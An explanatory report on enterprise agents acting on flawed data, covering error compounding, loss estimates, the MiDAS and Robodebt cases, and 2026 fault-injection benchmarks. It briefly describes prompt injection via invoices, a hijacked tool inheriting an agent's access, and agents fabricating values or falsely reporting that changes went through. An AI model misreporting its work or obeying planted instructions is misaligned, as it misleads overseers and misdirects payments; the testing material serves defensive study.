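# Autonomous enterprise agents acting on bad data: how errors spread, how they are traced, and what security exposure agents add

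## What an enterprise agent is and how it acts on data

An enterprise agent is a language model connected to a company's systems that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it can draft a letter or answer a question, but nothing happens until a person acts on the text. Companies turn it into an agent by giving it tools, which are functions it can call, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. It can then settle a supplier's invoice, change a customer's address or grant a refund, often without anyone checking the individual action first.

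Business records contain mistakes. An agent acts directly on these records, so a mistake can cause a payment to the wrong account before any employee has seen it. The people who run agents need to know how far a mistake can spread, whether anyone can trace it to its source, and what an outsider could achieve by planting one.

Large companies have taken up agents faster than small ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people run by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. The survey defined agents much as above, as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the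 share stayed at 22%. These figures rely on respondents' own descriptions of their employers. Respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, which are quite different uses from letting an agent pay bills.

Deloitte, another consultancy, used a stricter measure when it surveyed 501 senior leaders in the United States at about the same time. According to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), 15% had reached full use of several agents working together, 43% were expanding and 42% were still testing a few. Those shares add up to 100%, so they leave out companies with no agents.

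Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* describes enterprises that already run certain accounts payable (supplier payment) tasks from start to finish with minimal human intervention, though maturity varies widely between processes. However, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cyber agencies from five countries advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

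### One cycle of an agent that pays invoices

A manufacturer might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent is a loop in which ordinary software sends a language model text containing the company's instructions, the task and everything that has come up so far. The model outputs either a final answer or a request, in a fixed format, to call a tool. If the output is a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result (the tool return) to the text, and sends all the text to the model again.

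The model has no other source of information about the company. It cannot check a number with the purchasing office, and it cannot detect that a number in the supplier table is nine years old unless the query also returns a date.

One cycle goes like this:

1. The task arrives. A person or a timer starts the run with an instruction such as "pay the approved invoices that fall due this week". Data already enters here, because the instruction comes with the company's payment rules, and those can be out of date like anything else.
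2. The agent reads an invoice. Software extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the dates and the bank account from a PDF. This data enters from outside the company, from anyone who can get a document into the mailbox.
3. The agent queries the supplier table. This table is the company's system of record for suppliers, meaning the database it treats as authoritative for that kind of fact. Data enters again, this time from inside, and it carries more weight because the agent uses it to check the invoice.
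4. The model reasons. It writes out which supplier this is, whether the amount fits the order and whether to pay. Nothing new comes in, but the text stays in the loop, and a wrong conclusion written here becomes part of the input to every later step.
5. The agent calls the payment tool with an account number and an amount. An action leaves. The tool return is normally a confirmation, which means that the bank has accepted the instruction. It is no evidence that the company owed the money.
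6. The agent writes the result back. It marks the invoice as paid and perhaps updates the supplier's record. A second action leaves, less visible than the payment, and the next run will read what this one wrote.

A company can reverse a database entry more easily than a payment. An employee can correct the entry, but not the decisions that other people and other agents have already based on it. A payment to a stranger's account can't be erased, so it calls for a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the earlier one. The usual example is a refund, which requires the stranger to return the money.

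Microsoft sells an agent that does most of this. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices and extracts their contents. It looks for the supplier by registration number and by similarity of name and address. If exact matching fails, it uses AI to search past transactions and the supplier list. It then suggests an account for each line of the invoice and writes a draft. A person has to approve the draft before the invoice goes into the books, whereas the manufacturer's agent pays on its own.

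Microsoft's product bases its account suggestions on past invoices and accounting decisions, so a wrong classification that a hurried reviewer approves can affect later suggestions. Microsoft also suggests that customers not share the monitored mailbox's address with suppliers, so that employees receive each invoice first and have a chance to spot fraud before the agent reads it.

### Kinds of bad data

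"Bad data" covers several kinds of fault, and a check that finds one may miss another. The table gives an invoice example of each.

| Kind of bad data | Example in the invoice cycle |
|---|---|
| Wrong | A clerk typed another firm's bank account into the supplier's row. |
| Outdated | The supplier changed banks in March, and the table still holds the old account. |
| Incomplete | The supplier issued a credit note that nobody entered, so the agent pays the full sum. |
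| Duplicated | The supplier emails an invoice and later a scan of the same invoice, and the agent pays both. |
| Mislabelled | The currency field contains "EUR" beside an amount that the supplier billed in US dollars. |
| Correct but misread | The column "amount due" holds the sum before tax, no note explains this, and the agent pays it as the total. |
| Deliberately planted | A fraudster sends a convincing invoice in a real supplier's name with a different bank account. |

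Most of these reach the agent as silent errors, which are wrong values that look plausible, fit the expected format and come with no failure signal. An explicit failure reaches the agent as an error message or a refused request. For example, if the supplier table is offline, the query fails, and the agent can wait or ask for help. But if the table lists another firm's bank account for a supplier, the query succeeds and the agent gets no sign that the account is wrong.

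An outdated value was once correct, so it still matches the original paperwork. Its provenance, meaning where it came from, when it was created and what has changed it since, shows that it is outdated. A plain query for an account number doesn't return that information.

Unlike the other cases, the misread amount involves no wrong value. An employee could verify every figure in the column and the agent would still underpay. Saurabh Gupta, who runs a company that sells data products, gives another example in DQ Channels' *The Analyst Is No Longer in the Loop*. Someone asks for last quarter's gross margin. The figures are clean, but the business may calculate margin before or after freight, and with or without a discontinued product line. An experienced analyst would ask which calculation the person wanted, but Gupta writes that an agent will usually pick an interpretation and move on. BCG,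 a consultancy, refers to this problem when it lists "semantic consistency", along with completeness and timeliness, as a property of data that determines whether an agent's actions are safe.

Unlike an honest mistake, planted data is designed to get past checks. A typing error can produce a value so odd that a simple check stops it, but a fraudster picks a familiar supplier and an ordinary amount. Planted data can also be a sentence in the invoice that the agent treats as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection.

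The damage also depends on where the bad value is stored. A wrong amount on one invoice makes one payment wrong, but a wrong account in the supplier table misdirects every payment to that supplier until somebody notices. The second case is a shared-cause error, meaning one fault that makes many separate decisions wrong.

### The analyst, the script and the agent

Companies used the same flawed records before they had agents. Either a person read a report and decided what to do, or a script (a program that follows fixed rules) processed the records.

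If an accounts clerk has paid a Polish supplier for years and suddenly sees a bank account in another country, she will probably phone to check, even though no procedure tells her to. Gupta argues that this kind of human judgement worked as unofficial quality control, which nobody designed or paid for and few companies knew they relied on. The risk can therefore rise even when the records are no worse than last year, because the person who used to look at them no longer does.

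BCG makes a similar argument, as does Stephen Catanzano, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, in TechTarget's *The trust-at-speed paradox*. They say flawed data used to produce an inaccurate report but can now trigger transactions before a person can step in. Catanzano adds that an analyst's mistake usually stays contained, while an agent may make hundreds of further decisions before anyone intervenes. None of them counts the errors that people used to catch. Gupta and BCG also sell products or advice in this field, and Omdia does business with vendors that do. The reasoning holds without the count, but it slightly overstates how reliable people were, since fraudsters were persuading accounts departments to change suppliers' bank details long before agents existed.

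A script has no judgement, which makes its failures easier to reproduce and fix. Suppose its rule is to pay when the registration number matches and the invoice total equals the order total, and otherwise to stop. Given the same invoice and the same records, it does the same thing every time. If the table lists the wrong account for a supplier, the script will pay every invoice from that supplier into that account. But a programmer can rerun the failing invoice, reproduce the failure and change the rule. A competently written script also halts when a field that the rule needs is empty.

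Companies buy agents because scripts often halt. An agent can cope with an unfamiliar layout, a misspelt name or an incomplete instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list work on "underspecified objectives" among the differences between agents and earlier language-model systems. The problem is that agents are just as flexible when data is missing. If an invoice arrives without an order number, a script stops and a clerk asks the buyer. An agent may instead choose the open order that looks closest, and its written reasoning can sound as confident as if the number had been there.

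Designers try to prevent this by having the agent stop when it is unsure. Microsoft's agent asks for help when it cannot identify a supplier or classify a line, and it needs a person's approval to create a new supplier record. But the agent would have no reason to stop if a supplier record matched the invoice perfectly and contained an outdated bank account. Microsoft warns customers that the system cannot understand business context or evaluate accuracy the way humans can, and tells them to review every draft.

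An agent can also behave differently on two runs with identical data. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks among the likely ones with some randomness. A small early difference, such as which table the agent queries first, changes the text the model works from afterwards. The agent might therefore flag the missing order number on Monday but pay on Tuesday. The six agencies list unpredictable behaviour among the risks of agents, including the chaining of tools in sequences nobody anticipated. This makes faults harder to trace, because a rerun that goes well does not show that the fault has gone.

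### Explanation, audit trail and security exposure

Suppose the agent has paid a stranger, and the finance director asks it why. The agent will give an explanation, but because a language model produces plausible text, that explanation might name the real cause or only a likely one. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the action.

An audit trail is a protected record from which an authorised person can reconstruct what the agent read, decided and did. Much of it is built from the trace, the ordered record of one run's inputs, model outputs, tool calls and tool returns. In Microsoft's product, a side panel displays the agent's stated reasons for choosing a supplier or an account, and a separate timeline lists the steps from the arrival of the email to the finished draft. The stated reasons can be inaccurate even when the timeline is accurate. The agent also has its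 own user identity, so anyone reading the records can tell its entries from an employee's.

Security exposure is the data, tools and underlying systems that an attacker can reach through the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners observe that every component a company adds to an agent, such as a tool, data source or memory, gives attackers another way in. Their main remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task.

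Weakness in one of these areas makes the others worse. Without a sound audit trail, nobody can check an explanation against what the agent actually read, so a planted record may stay in place. Wide access then increases the harm the record can do during the detection delay, the time from the first wrong action until someone notices.

The agencies illustrate the connection with an invented company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of that access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs record these actions under the name of a trusted agent, so they look legitimate and the company takes longer to find out.

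## Estimating the damage from one wrong record

A wrong record can cost a company almost nothing or a great deal, depending on how many decisions rely on it and how long it stays in place. Estimating the cost means accounting for two ways that errors grow. Within one run, every extra step gives the agent another chance to go wrong. Across many runs, one bad record can cause the same wrong decision hundreds of times, even if the agent handles every step perfectly.

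### Errors across the steps of one run

Let p be the chance that the agent gets any one step wrong. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, a run of n steps contains no error with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 10-step run without error about 90% of the time, and a 100-step run about 37% of the time. IMD's *Taming the AI Agent Wild West* (2025) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, warning that with a 1% error rate and a plan of 5,000 steps, "that 1% compounds like compound interest". By the formula, such a plan would have practically no chance of finishing without error.

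Real agents break both assumptions. The steps of a run share text and often records, so their errors are not independent. If the model matches an invoice to the wrong supplier early, it will probably fetch the wrong account and pay the wrong firm, and a second agent that reads the result can repeat the mistake.

Invoices also differ in difficulty. Suppose one invoice in ten is a messy scan, and the agent gets 10% of its steps wrong on those and none wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is 1% per step. Over 100 steps, about 90% of runs would contain no error, compared with 37% under the formula, because all the errors occur in the runs on messy scans.

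Agents also correct some of their errors. A bank may reject an account number that doesn't exist, and the agent can then look the number up again. If the agent repairs nine errors in ten before they matter, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and a 100-step run succeeds about 90% of the time. This doesn't help with silent errors, because no rejection alerts the agent to them.

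The formula is therefore more useful as a warning about long tasks than as a forecast. A company will learn more by counting how many complete runs end with a wrong result than by multiplying the success rates of single steps.

### One record behind many decisions

A company that pays 1,000 invoices, each with a 1% chance of a wrong payment, should expect about 10 wrong payments. If the errors are independent, for instance because each comes from a separate typing slip, the standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Most batches would then contain between 4 and 16 wrong payments, and more than 20 would be very rare.

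If all 1,000 payments instead depend on one shared record that has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average is still 10 wrong payments per batch, but each batch contains either none (a 99% chance) or 1,000 (a 1% chance). The standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 100.

A real supplier table falls in between. If 50 suppliers send 20 invoices each, and each supplier's record has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average number of errors is again 10 and the standard deviation is about 14. If ρ measures how strongly errors in any two decisions go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always), the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For the 1,000 invoices, raising ρ from 0 to just 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, to about 10.

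This makes a good track record less reassuring. With one shared record, 99 companies in 100 would see a perfect batch and might conclude that their agent was safe. A finance department that budgeted for the average of 10 wrong payments would have the wrong amount every time.

### A formula for the loss

Once a fault exists, a company can estimate what it costs:

loss = decisions per day × share affected × cost per error × (detection delay + time to stop)

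The detection delay runs from the first wrong action until someone notices. The time to stop runs from then until the wrong actions cease.

The figures in this example are invented. A manufacturer's agent pays 1,200 invoices a day and calculates each payment from a price list. After an update, the list gives some parts' prices per box, but the agent reads them as prices per item. The mistake affects 3% of invoices, or 36 a day, and the company overpays by $400 on each. An employee notices after 14 days, and the company needs another three to find the cause and halt the payments. Over those 17 days, the agent makes 612 wrong payments and the company loses $244,800.

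Each day the error goes undetected costs this company $14,400. The company can count its invoices and query its database to find how many used the faulty column. The detection delay is much harder to estimate in advance, and it depends partly on who loses money. An underpaid supplier will complain within weeks, but an overpaid one has little reason to.

The formula assumes that faults of every size go unnoticed for equally long. In practice someone would probably query a $400,000 overpayment the same day, so multiplying the largest conceivable error by the longest conceivable delay overstates the loss. The formula also ignores whatever the company later recovers from its suppliers. On the other hand, it leaves out staff time and any harm that is hard to express in money. It gives the loss from one fault, so a yearly estimate also needs the number of such faults in a year.

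### What a daily sample would find

The manufacturer could have an employee check 50 randomly chosen invoices each day. Suppose the employee has an 80% chance of recognising the pricing error on an affected invoice. The employee then has a 2.4% chance (3% × 80%) of finding the fault on each sampled invoice, and about a 70% chance (1 − 0.976^50) of finding it in a day's sample. The chance of having found it rises to 91% after two days and 97% after three.

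Rarer faults take longer to find. In the table, only the number of invoices the fault affects changes, while the 1,200 invoices, the sample of 50 and the 80% stay the same. The results assume the employee reviews each day's sample the same day.

| Invoices affected per day | Chance of finding the fault on a given day | Average wait | Average number of wrong payments by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (3%) | 70% | 1.4 days | 51 |
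| 12 (1%) | 33% | 3.0 days | 36 |
| 6 (0.5%) | 18% | 5.5 days | 33 |
| 2 (about 0.2%) | 6% | 15.5 days | 31 |

The wait before discovery grows more than tenfold from the top row to the bottom, but the number of wrong payments stays between about 30 and 50 because each one has the same chance, about one in 30, of being sampled and noticed by the employee. Random sampling therefore limits how many payments go wrong before discovery, but it does much less to limit the money lost when each error is large. If the two invoices a day in the bottom row came from a supplier with a wrong bank account, and each was for $5,000, the company would send about $155,000 to a stranger before the employee caught the error. The pricing error would have cost about $20,000 by discovery.

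In the pricing example, the sample would cut the total loss from $244,800 to about $64,000. Most of the remaining loss comes from the three days the company needs to stop the payments after discovering the fault.

These numbers depend heavily on the 80%. If the employee checks each invoice against the same faulty price list, the figures will agree and the chance of spotting the error is close to zero. The check has to use another source, such as the signed contract or the supplier's own quotation. The employee also has to recognise a pattern, because correcting a single overpaid invoice leaves the price list wrong.

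### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Companies rarely publish how long their agents' errors lasted. Better records exist for three automated systems that predate language-model agents, and in two of them the errors continued for years.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) around 2013. According to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020), MiDAS searched claimants' records for discrepancies, flagged a case and generated a questionnaire. It then decided whether the claimant had committed fraud, issued a notice and started collection, which could mean intercepting a tax refund or garnishing wages.

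The data fault was that MiDAS inferred too much from a mismatch between records. According to an opinion in the same litigation, available on the legal database vLex, a discrepancy between an employer's record and a claimant's application was enough to flag the file, and this could happen to people who had truthfully reported no income in some weeks. A mismatch alone doesn't show which record is wrong or that anybody lied.

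Claimants had ten days to reply by answering multiple-choice questions, and certain answers triggered a finding of fraud. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), which summarises a later appeal ruling, the software also treated a failure to return the questionnaire as grounds for a fraud finding. A claimant who never saw the questions could therefore be found to have committed fraud.

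The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency took roughly two years to change course. It stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). That autumn, the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings. A state audit the following April still found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them (FOX 17, 2016). Without that information, an innocent claimant would have struggled to point out the mistake.

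The number of people wrongly accused is uncertain. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported that about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 were under review. The agency had reversed about 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year. An earlier review found errors in 93% of cases that the computer had decided, according to the Associated Press (2017). The two reviews probably covered different groups of cases, so neither percentage describes all of MiDAS's decisions. Michigan Radio's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022) gives "as many as 40,000 people" as the possible size of a class action rather than a count of false accusations.

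The compensation reached far fewer people. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, which a court approved in January 2024. The number is small partly because the Michigan Supreme Court had restricted the class to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

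The district court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Unlike an agent, it followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of yes-or-no rules, so its mistakes were reproducible. Even so, Gongwer, a political news service, wrote years later that the state had never really said whether the software had malfunctioned or people had set the wrong criteria for fraud. This question would be harder to answer for an agent whose behaviour can vary from run to run. An agent could do better at reading a claimant's written explanation, which a multiple-choice form has no room for. But the decision to treat silence as confirmation was organisational, and a company could make it with an agent too, for example by emailing a supplier about a change of bank account and letting the agent accept the change if no reply arrives.

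### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an Australian government programme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It used correct annual income figures from the tax office for a purpose they didn't suit. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the welfare department divided each person's annual income equally among the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they failed to.

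In an invented example, someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. Averaging the income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The person truthfully reports no earnings from January onwards, so the system would wrongly count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of those fortnights. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission into the scheme pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

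According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. That is roughly A$4,070 claimed per person and A$1,970 recovered per person who paid. The class action had about 648,000 members, a figure some accounts might confuse with the number harmed by averaging. About 202,000 of those members would receive nothing under the settlement because their debts weren't based on averaging or because they had owed at least as much as they paid.

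The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, after a pilot that Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* dates to early 2015. The date of detection depends on whose knowledge counts. Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Royal Commission's view that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. Using the 2017 date, the detection delay was about 18 months and the time to stop was nearly three years, or about two-thirds of the scheme's life.

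There were many complaints and checks in those years. The department paused the system in January 2017 after public criticism, but resumed it after the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015.

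A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the government kept the scheme. The rulings resemble the invoice sample, in which an employee can correct one payment without anyone fixing the price list. To address this gap, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant issues and bring them to senior officers, and that it give frontline staff a better way to pass on what they see. The Royal Commission's preface, which APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reproduces, also criticises four oversight bodies, including the Ombudsman's office and the tribunal, for not hindering the scheme.

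The New Daily (2026) reported that the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That figure probably includes withdrawn demands, because the A$1.763 billion in demands, the A$112 million settlement of 2021 and the further settlement of up to A$548.5 million in 2026 add up to A$2.42 billion. Those demands were never real debts, so cancelling them cost the government only money it had no right to. The two settlements come to about A$660 million. Neither total measures the harm to people. The 2026 ruling refers to many documented deaths connected with Robodebt demands, and the settlement added a category for people who suffered psychiatric illness as a result of such a death.

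Agents could make much the same data error as Robodebt. An agent that looks for a monthly figure and finds an annual one might divide by twelve and get a wrong figure, even though every number it read was correct. The institutional failure is less comparable. Officials had received legal warnings before the scheme started, and some concealed what they knew, so better error detection would probably not have stopped it. Still, a company's estimate of the time to stop a system should allow for people who have reasons to keep it running. In Robodebt's case, the government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

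### Unity's advertising model

Unity sells software for making video games and runs an advertising business for games. Its Audience Pinpointer tool uses a model trained on data to help place advertisements. In Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), chief executive John Riccitiello told investors that the advertising business had been strong in January and then slowed sharply in February and March.

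Unity gave two causes for the missing revenue. A fault in its platform had made Audience Pinpointer less accurate, and some of its training data had lost its value, partly because the company took in bad data from a large customer. In May 2022, Unity forecast that the two problems together would reduce that year's revenue by about $110 million. This was not a final figure, and Unity didn't divide it between the two causes, so accounts that attribute the whole sum to bad customer data go further than the company did.

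Unity didn't disclose when its engineers discovered the problem or how many customers it affected. The slowdown began in February, and Unity (2022) had scheduled its results for 10 May, so the company found the fault within about three months at most, far sooner than in Michigan or Australia. One likely reason is that the losses were Unity's own and showed up in its revenue, while in the two government cases they fell on people outside the organisation that made the errors.

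Unity's checks had not caught the problem in time. Riccitiello said the company had "built more for growth and less for resiliency", and that it was now deploying monitoring, alerting and recovery systems for data problems. An advertisement shown to the wrong player produces no error message, and the player has no reason to complain.

The losses also continued after the discovery. Unity expected about 60% of the $110 million to fall in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. Those shares add up to 100%, so the estimate seems to leave out the slump in February and March. Engineers had to rebuild the data and then retrain the model before customers could increase their spending again. The repair also delayed new products, because their teams had to help with it. For a system like this, the loss formula needs an extra term for recovery time.

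Most enterprise agents would recover faster than Unity did. Unity's model had learned from the bad data during training, so correcting a record wasn't enough to fix it. An agent that looks up a supplier's bank account when it makes a payment will use the right one as soon as someone corrects the table. The exception is an agent that has already written wrong results into other records, because later runs may read those too. Enterprise agents are more like Unity in where their bad data can come from. Unity's came from a customer, and even a company that maintains its own records carefully may depend on data from outsiders.

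### What surveys of agent failures can show

Survey results on how often agents do harm can be hard to interpret. In *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, an article for the technology site TechRadar, Cawley (2026) reported that these incidents had affected the firms' business or customers. TechRadar tags the article with the name of Dataiku, a company that sells AI software, which suggests but doesn't prove that Dataiku paid for the survey. The headline also omits details needed to make sense of "over half": how many firms took part, who answered for them and how the question described an agent that had "gone rogue". That phrase could cover anything from a deleted database to a badly worded email.

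*The trust problem with agentic AI is really a data problem* (Hale, 2026), from the same site, covers another report. TechRadar tags the article with the name of Boomi, which sells software for connecting companies' data. The title's claim would suit such a company, which is a reason to look for independent support rather than to reject the claim. The McKinsey and Deloitte surveys in the previous section had clearer methods, but the figures taken from them measure how widely companies use agents, not how often those agents cause damage.

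Even a well-designed survey of this kind wouldn't produce an incident rate per run, because it counts firms rather than runs. Suppose half of all firms have had at least one incident, and incidents are independent. If each firm has run its agents 1,000 times, the rate is about one incident in 1,440 runs. If each has run them a million times, it is about one in 1.4 million. The survey result is the same in both cases. The survey would also count a firm that made one wrong payment the same as one that, like the invented manufacturer, made 612 from a single fault.

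Respondents can only report incidents that someone has noticed, so surveys can miss some. An official at Michigan's unemployment agency who answered such a survey in 2014 might have reported none. Surveys can also overstate the rate, because people who have had a bad experience may be more likely to respond. A company that wants a rate for the loss formula would do better to count its own agent's runs, define "harmful action" in advance, and have someone check a random sample of runs against independent records.

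## Testing whether an agent notices wrong data

The loss formula counts every decision that uses a faulty record as wrong. In practice, an agent might notice the fault and stop. A company can measure how often this happens by planting errors in a test copy of its systems. Several research groups ran such experiments in 2026. Their agents missed most of the errors that looked plausible, and sometimes reported a wrong value even after questioning it in their reasoning.

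### How to plant an error

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, describe a design that a company could copy. For the manufacturer's invoice agent, it would have six steps:

1. Record a correct run. A supplier bills 500 valves at $14.20 each. The agent looks up the agreed price, finds $12.40 and holds the payment. The tester saves the trace.
2. Choose one value that a tool returned, that a later step used and that affects the outcome. Here it is the agreed price.
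3. Pick a plausible wrong value that would change the outcome. If the price list showed $14.20, the invoice would look correct and the agent would pay. If it showed $12.90, the agent would still hold the payment, so the test would reveal nothing.
4. Make three copies of the trace up to that point. One contains the correct price, one the wrong price, and one an explicit failure, such as a message that the price list is offline. Everything else stays the same.
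5. Let the agent continue freely from each copy. It can query the price list again, open the contract, ask a person or pay.
6. Score three things separately: whether the agent noticed a problem, whether it checked the value again, and whether the final result was right.

The copy with the correct price shows how often the agent fails even with good data, and the explicit failure shows how well it recovers after being told that something is wrong. If it handles the explicit failure well but the wrong price badly, its main weakness is noticing errors rather than fixing them. The tester should also include invoices that should be paid, because an agent that held every invoice would pass the valve example without checking anything.

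Starting from a saved trace ensures that every model meets the same error at the same point. In a free run, an agent that never opened the price list would appear immune to an error in it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), agents ran freely, and in 118 of 2,100 runs the agent never made the call that would have triggered the planned fault.

Errors can also be planted incorrectly. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) audited 3,319 alterations in their logs and flagged 204 in which their software had changed the first number in the output instead of the one that mattered. Automatic checks can prevent some of these mistakes. The test software in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) confirms that clean runs contain no fault and that each planted fault occurs exactly once.

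The tester also has to change every copy of the value. In one experiment by Tao and Yin, a tool returned each number in three formats. The model still answered 20 of 24 questions correctly when they altered only one format, but none when they altered all three. A tester who leaves a correct copy in the tool return will overestimate how well the agent handles wrong data.

Comparing an agent's final result with a known answer works better than judging it from a general impression of the agent's behaviour. Kaynar and colleagues had two language models sort the same runs into types of behaviour, and the two agreed on only 67% of them. When the models compared final answers with the correct ones, they agreed on 94%. If the agent's job is to change a record, the tester should check the record rather than rely on the agent's account. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026)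 reports 290 runs in which a model made a false claim, most often that a change had gone through when the system had refused it.

### How often agents miss a plausible error

Zhang and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Tencent, built 167 matched cases from nine e-commerce workflows. The tasks included recommending products and coaching people who sell on live video. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

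The models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks when given the correct value, 51% to 56% when there was an explicit failure, and only 28% to 40% when there was a silent error. They noticed the silent error in 21% to 34% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but silent errors still cut its success rate to 53% of what it was with correct data. In 146 of the 167 cases, the wrong value would have changed a recommendation or other business result.

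The absolute success rates are less certain than the drop in success, because the language model that marked the answers, GLM-5, was stricter than people. On a sample of 100 runs, human readers accepted 89 answers and GLM-5 accepted 69. Since 37 of the runs contained a silent error and the readers rejected only 11 answers in total, they must have accepted at least 26 of the 37, or 70%, which is far above the published range. The sample may have been unusually easy, because GLM-5's published success rates would predict at most about 58 accepted answers, not 69. Silent errors probably lower success, since GLM-5 marked all three versions of each case, but a more lenient marker might find a smaller drop.

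In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools and measured the adoption rate, the share of cases in which an agent carries a planted wrong value into its final answer. They rewrote web search results to contain a wrong answer, replaced one main claim in each summary from a sub-agent (a second model that summarises documents on request), and altered the numbers returned by a tool that runs code. When the errors were plausible, the average adoption rate was 68.0% for web search, 40.1% for the sub-agent and 35.5% for code.

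People give an agent tools to find out what it doesn't know, so adopting a wrong result doesn't by itself show that the agent trusts its tools too much. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly without a tool. On these, wrong search results replaced the right answer 56.4% of the time, and wrong code output did so 33.5% of the time. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results.

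Most of those 14 models were fairly small, so the researchers repeated the search test on a subset of questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Each adopted the plausible error about half the time, and in 33% to 40% of cases they gave up a correct answer they already had.

Tao and Yin tested data analysis in their benchmark, ToxicBench. Agents answered questions about small tables, such as which shop had the highest revenue, while software altered one tool result but left the table itself correct. With GPT-5.4-mini in three agent frameworks, the agents' success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, from 92–99% to 59–67%. The altered value reached the agent in only 74% to 86% of runs. If the other runs were unaffected, the drop among agents that saw the error was roughly 30 to 53 points.

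Kaynar and colleagues studied a wider range of faults in RetryRealistic, a test environment that uses real files and databases. Most of their nine fault types were explicit, such as a locked database or a refused permission. Of 2,100 runs, 45.6% ended in a correct answer, 37.1% in an honest failure and 17.3% in a fabrication, where the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

| Study | Models tested as agents | Could the agent still find the right value? | Main result |
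|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Yes, by repeating the query | Success fell from 72–83% to 28–40% |
| Yang and colleagues | 14, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash, plus four stronger models on search | Sometimes, from its own knowledge; running the code again gave altered numbers | Adoption of 68.0% (search), 40.1% (sub-agent) and 35.5% (code) |
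| Tao and Yin | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.6-35B | Yes, in the main test, because only one return was wrong | Success fell by 26–39 points for GPT-5.4-mini |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes, by another route built into each task | 17.3% of runs ended in fabrication |

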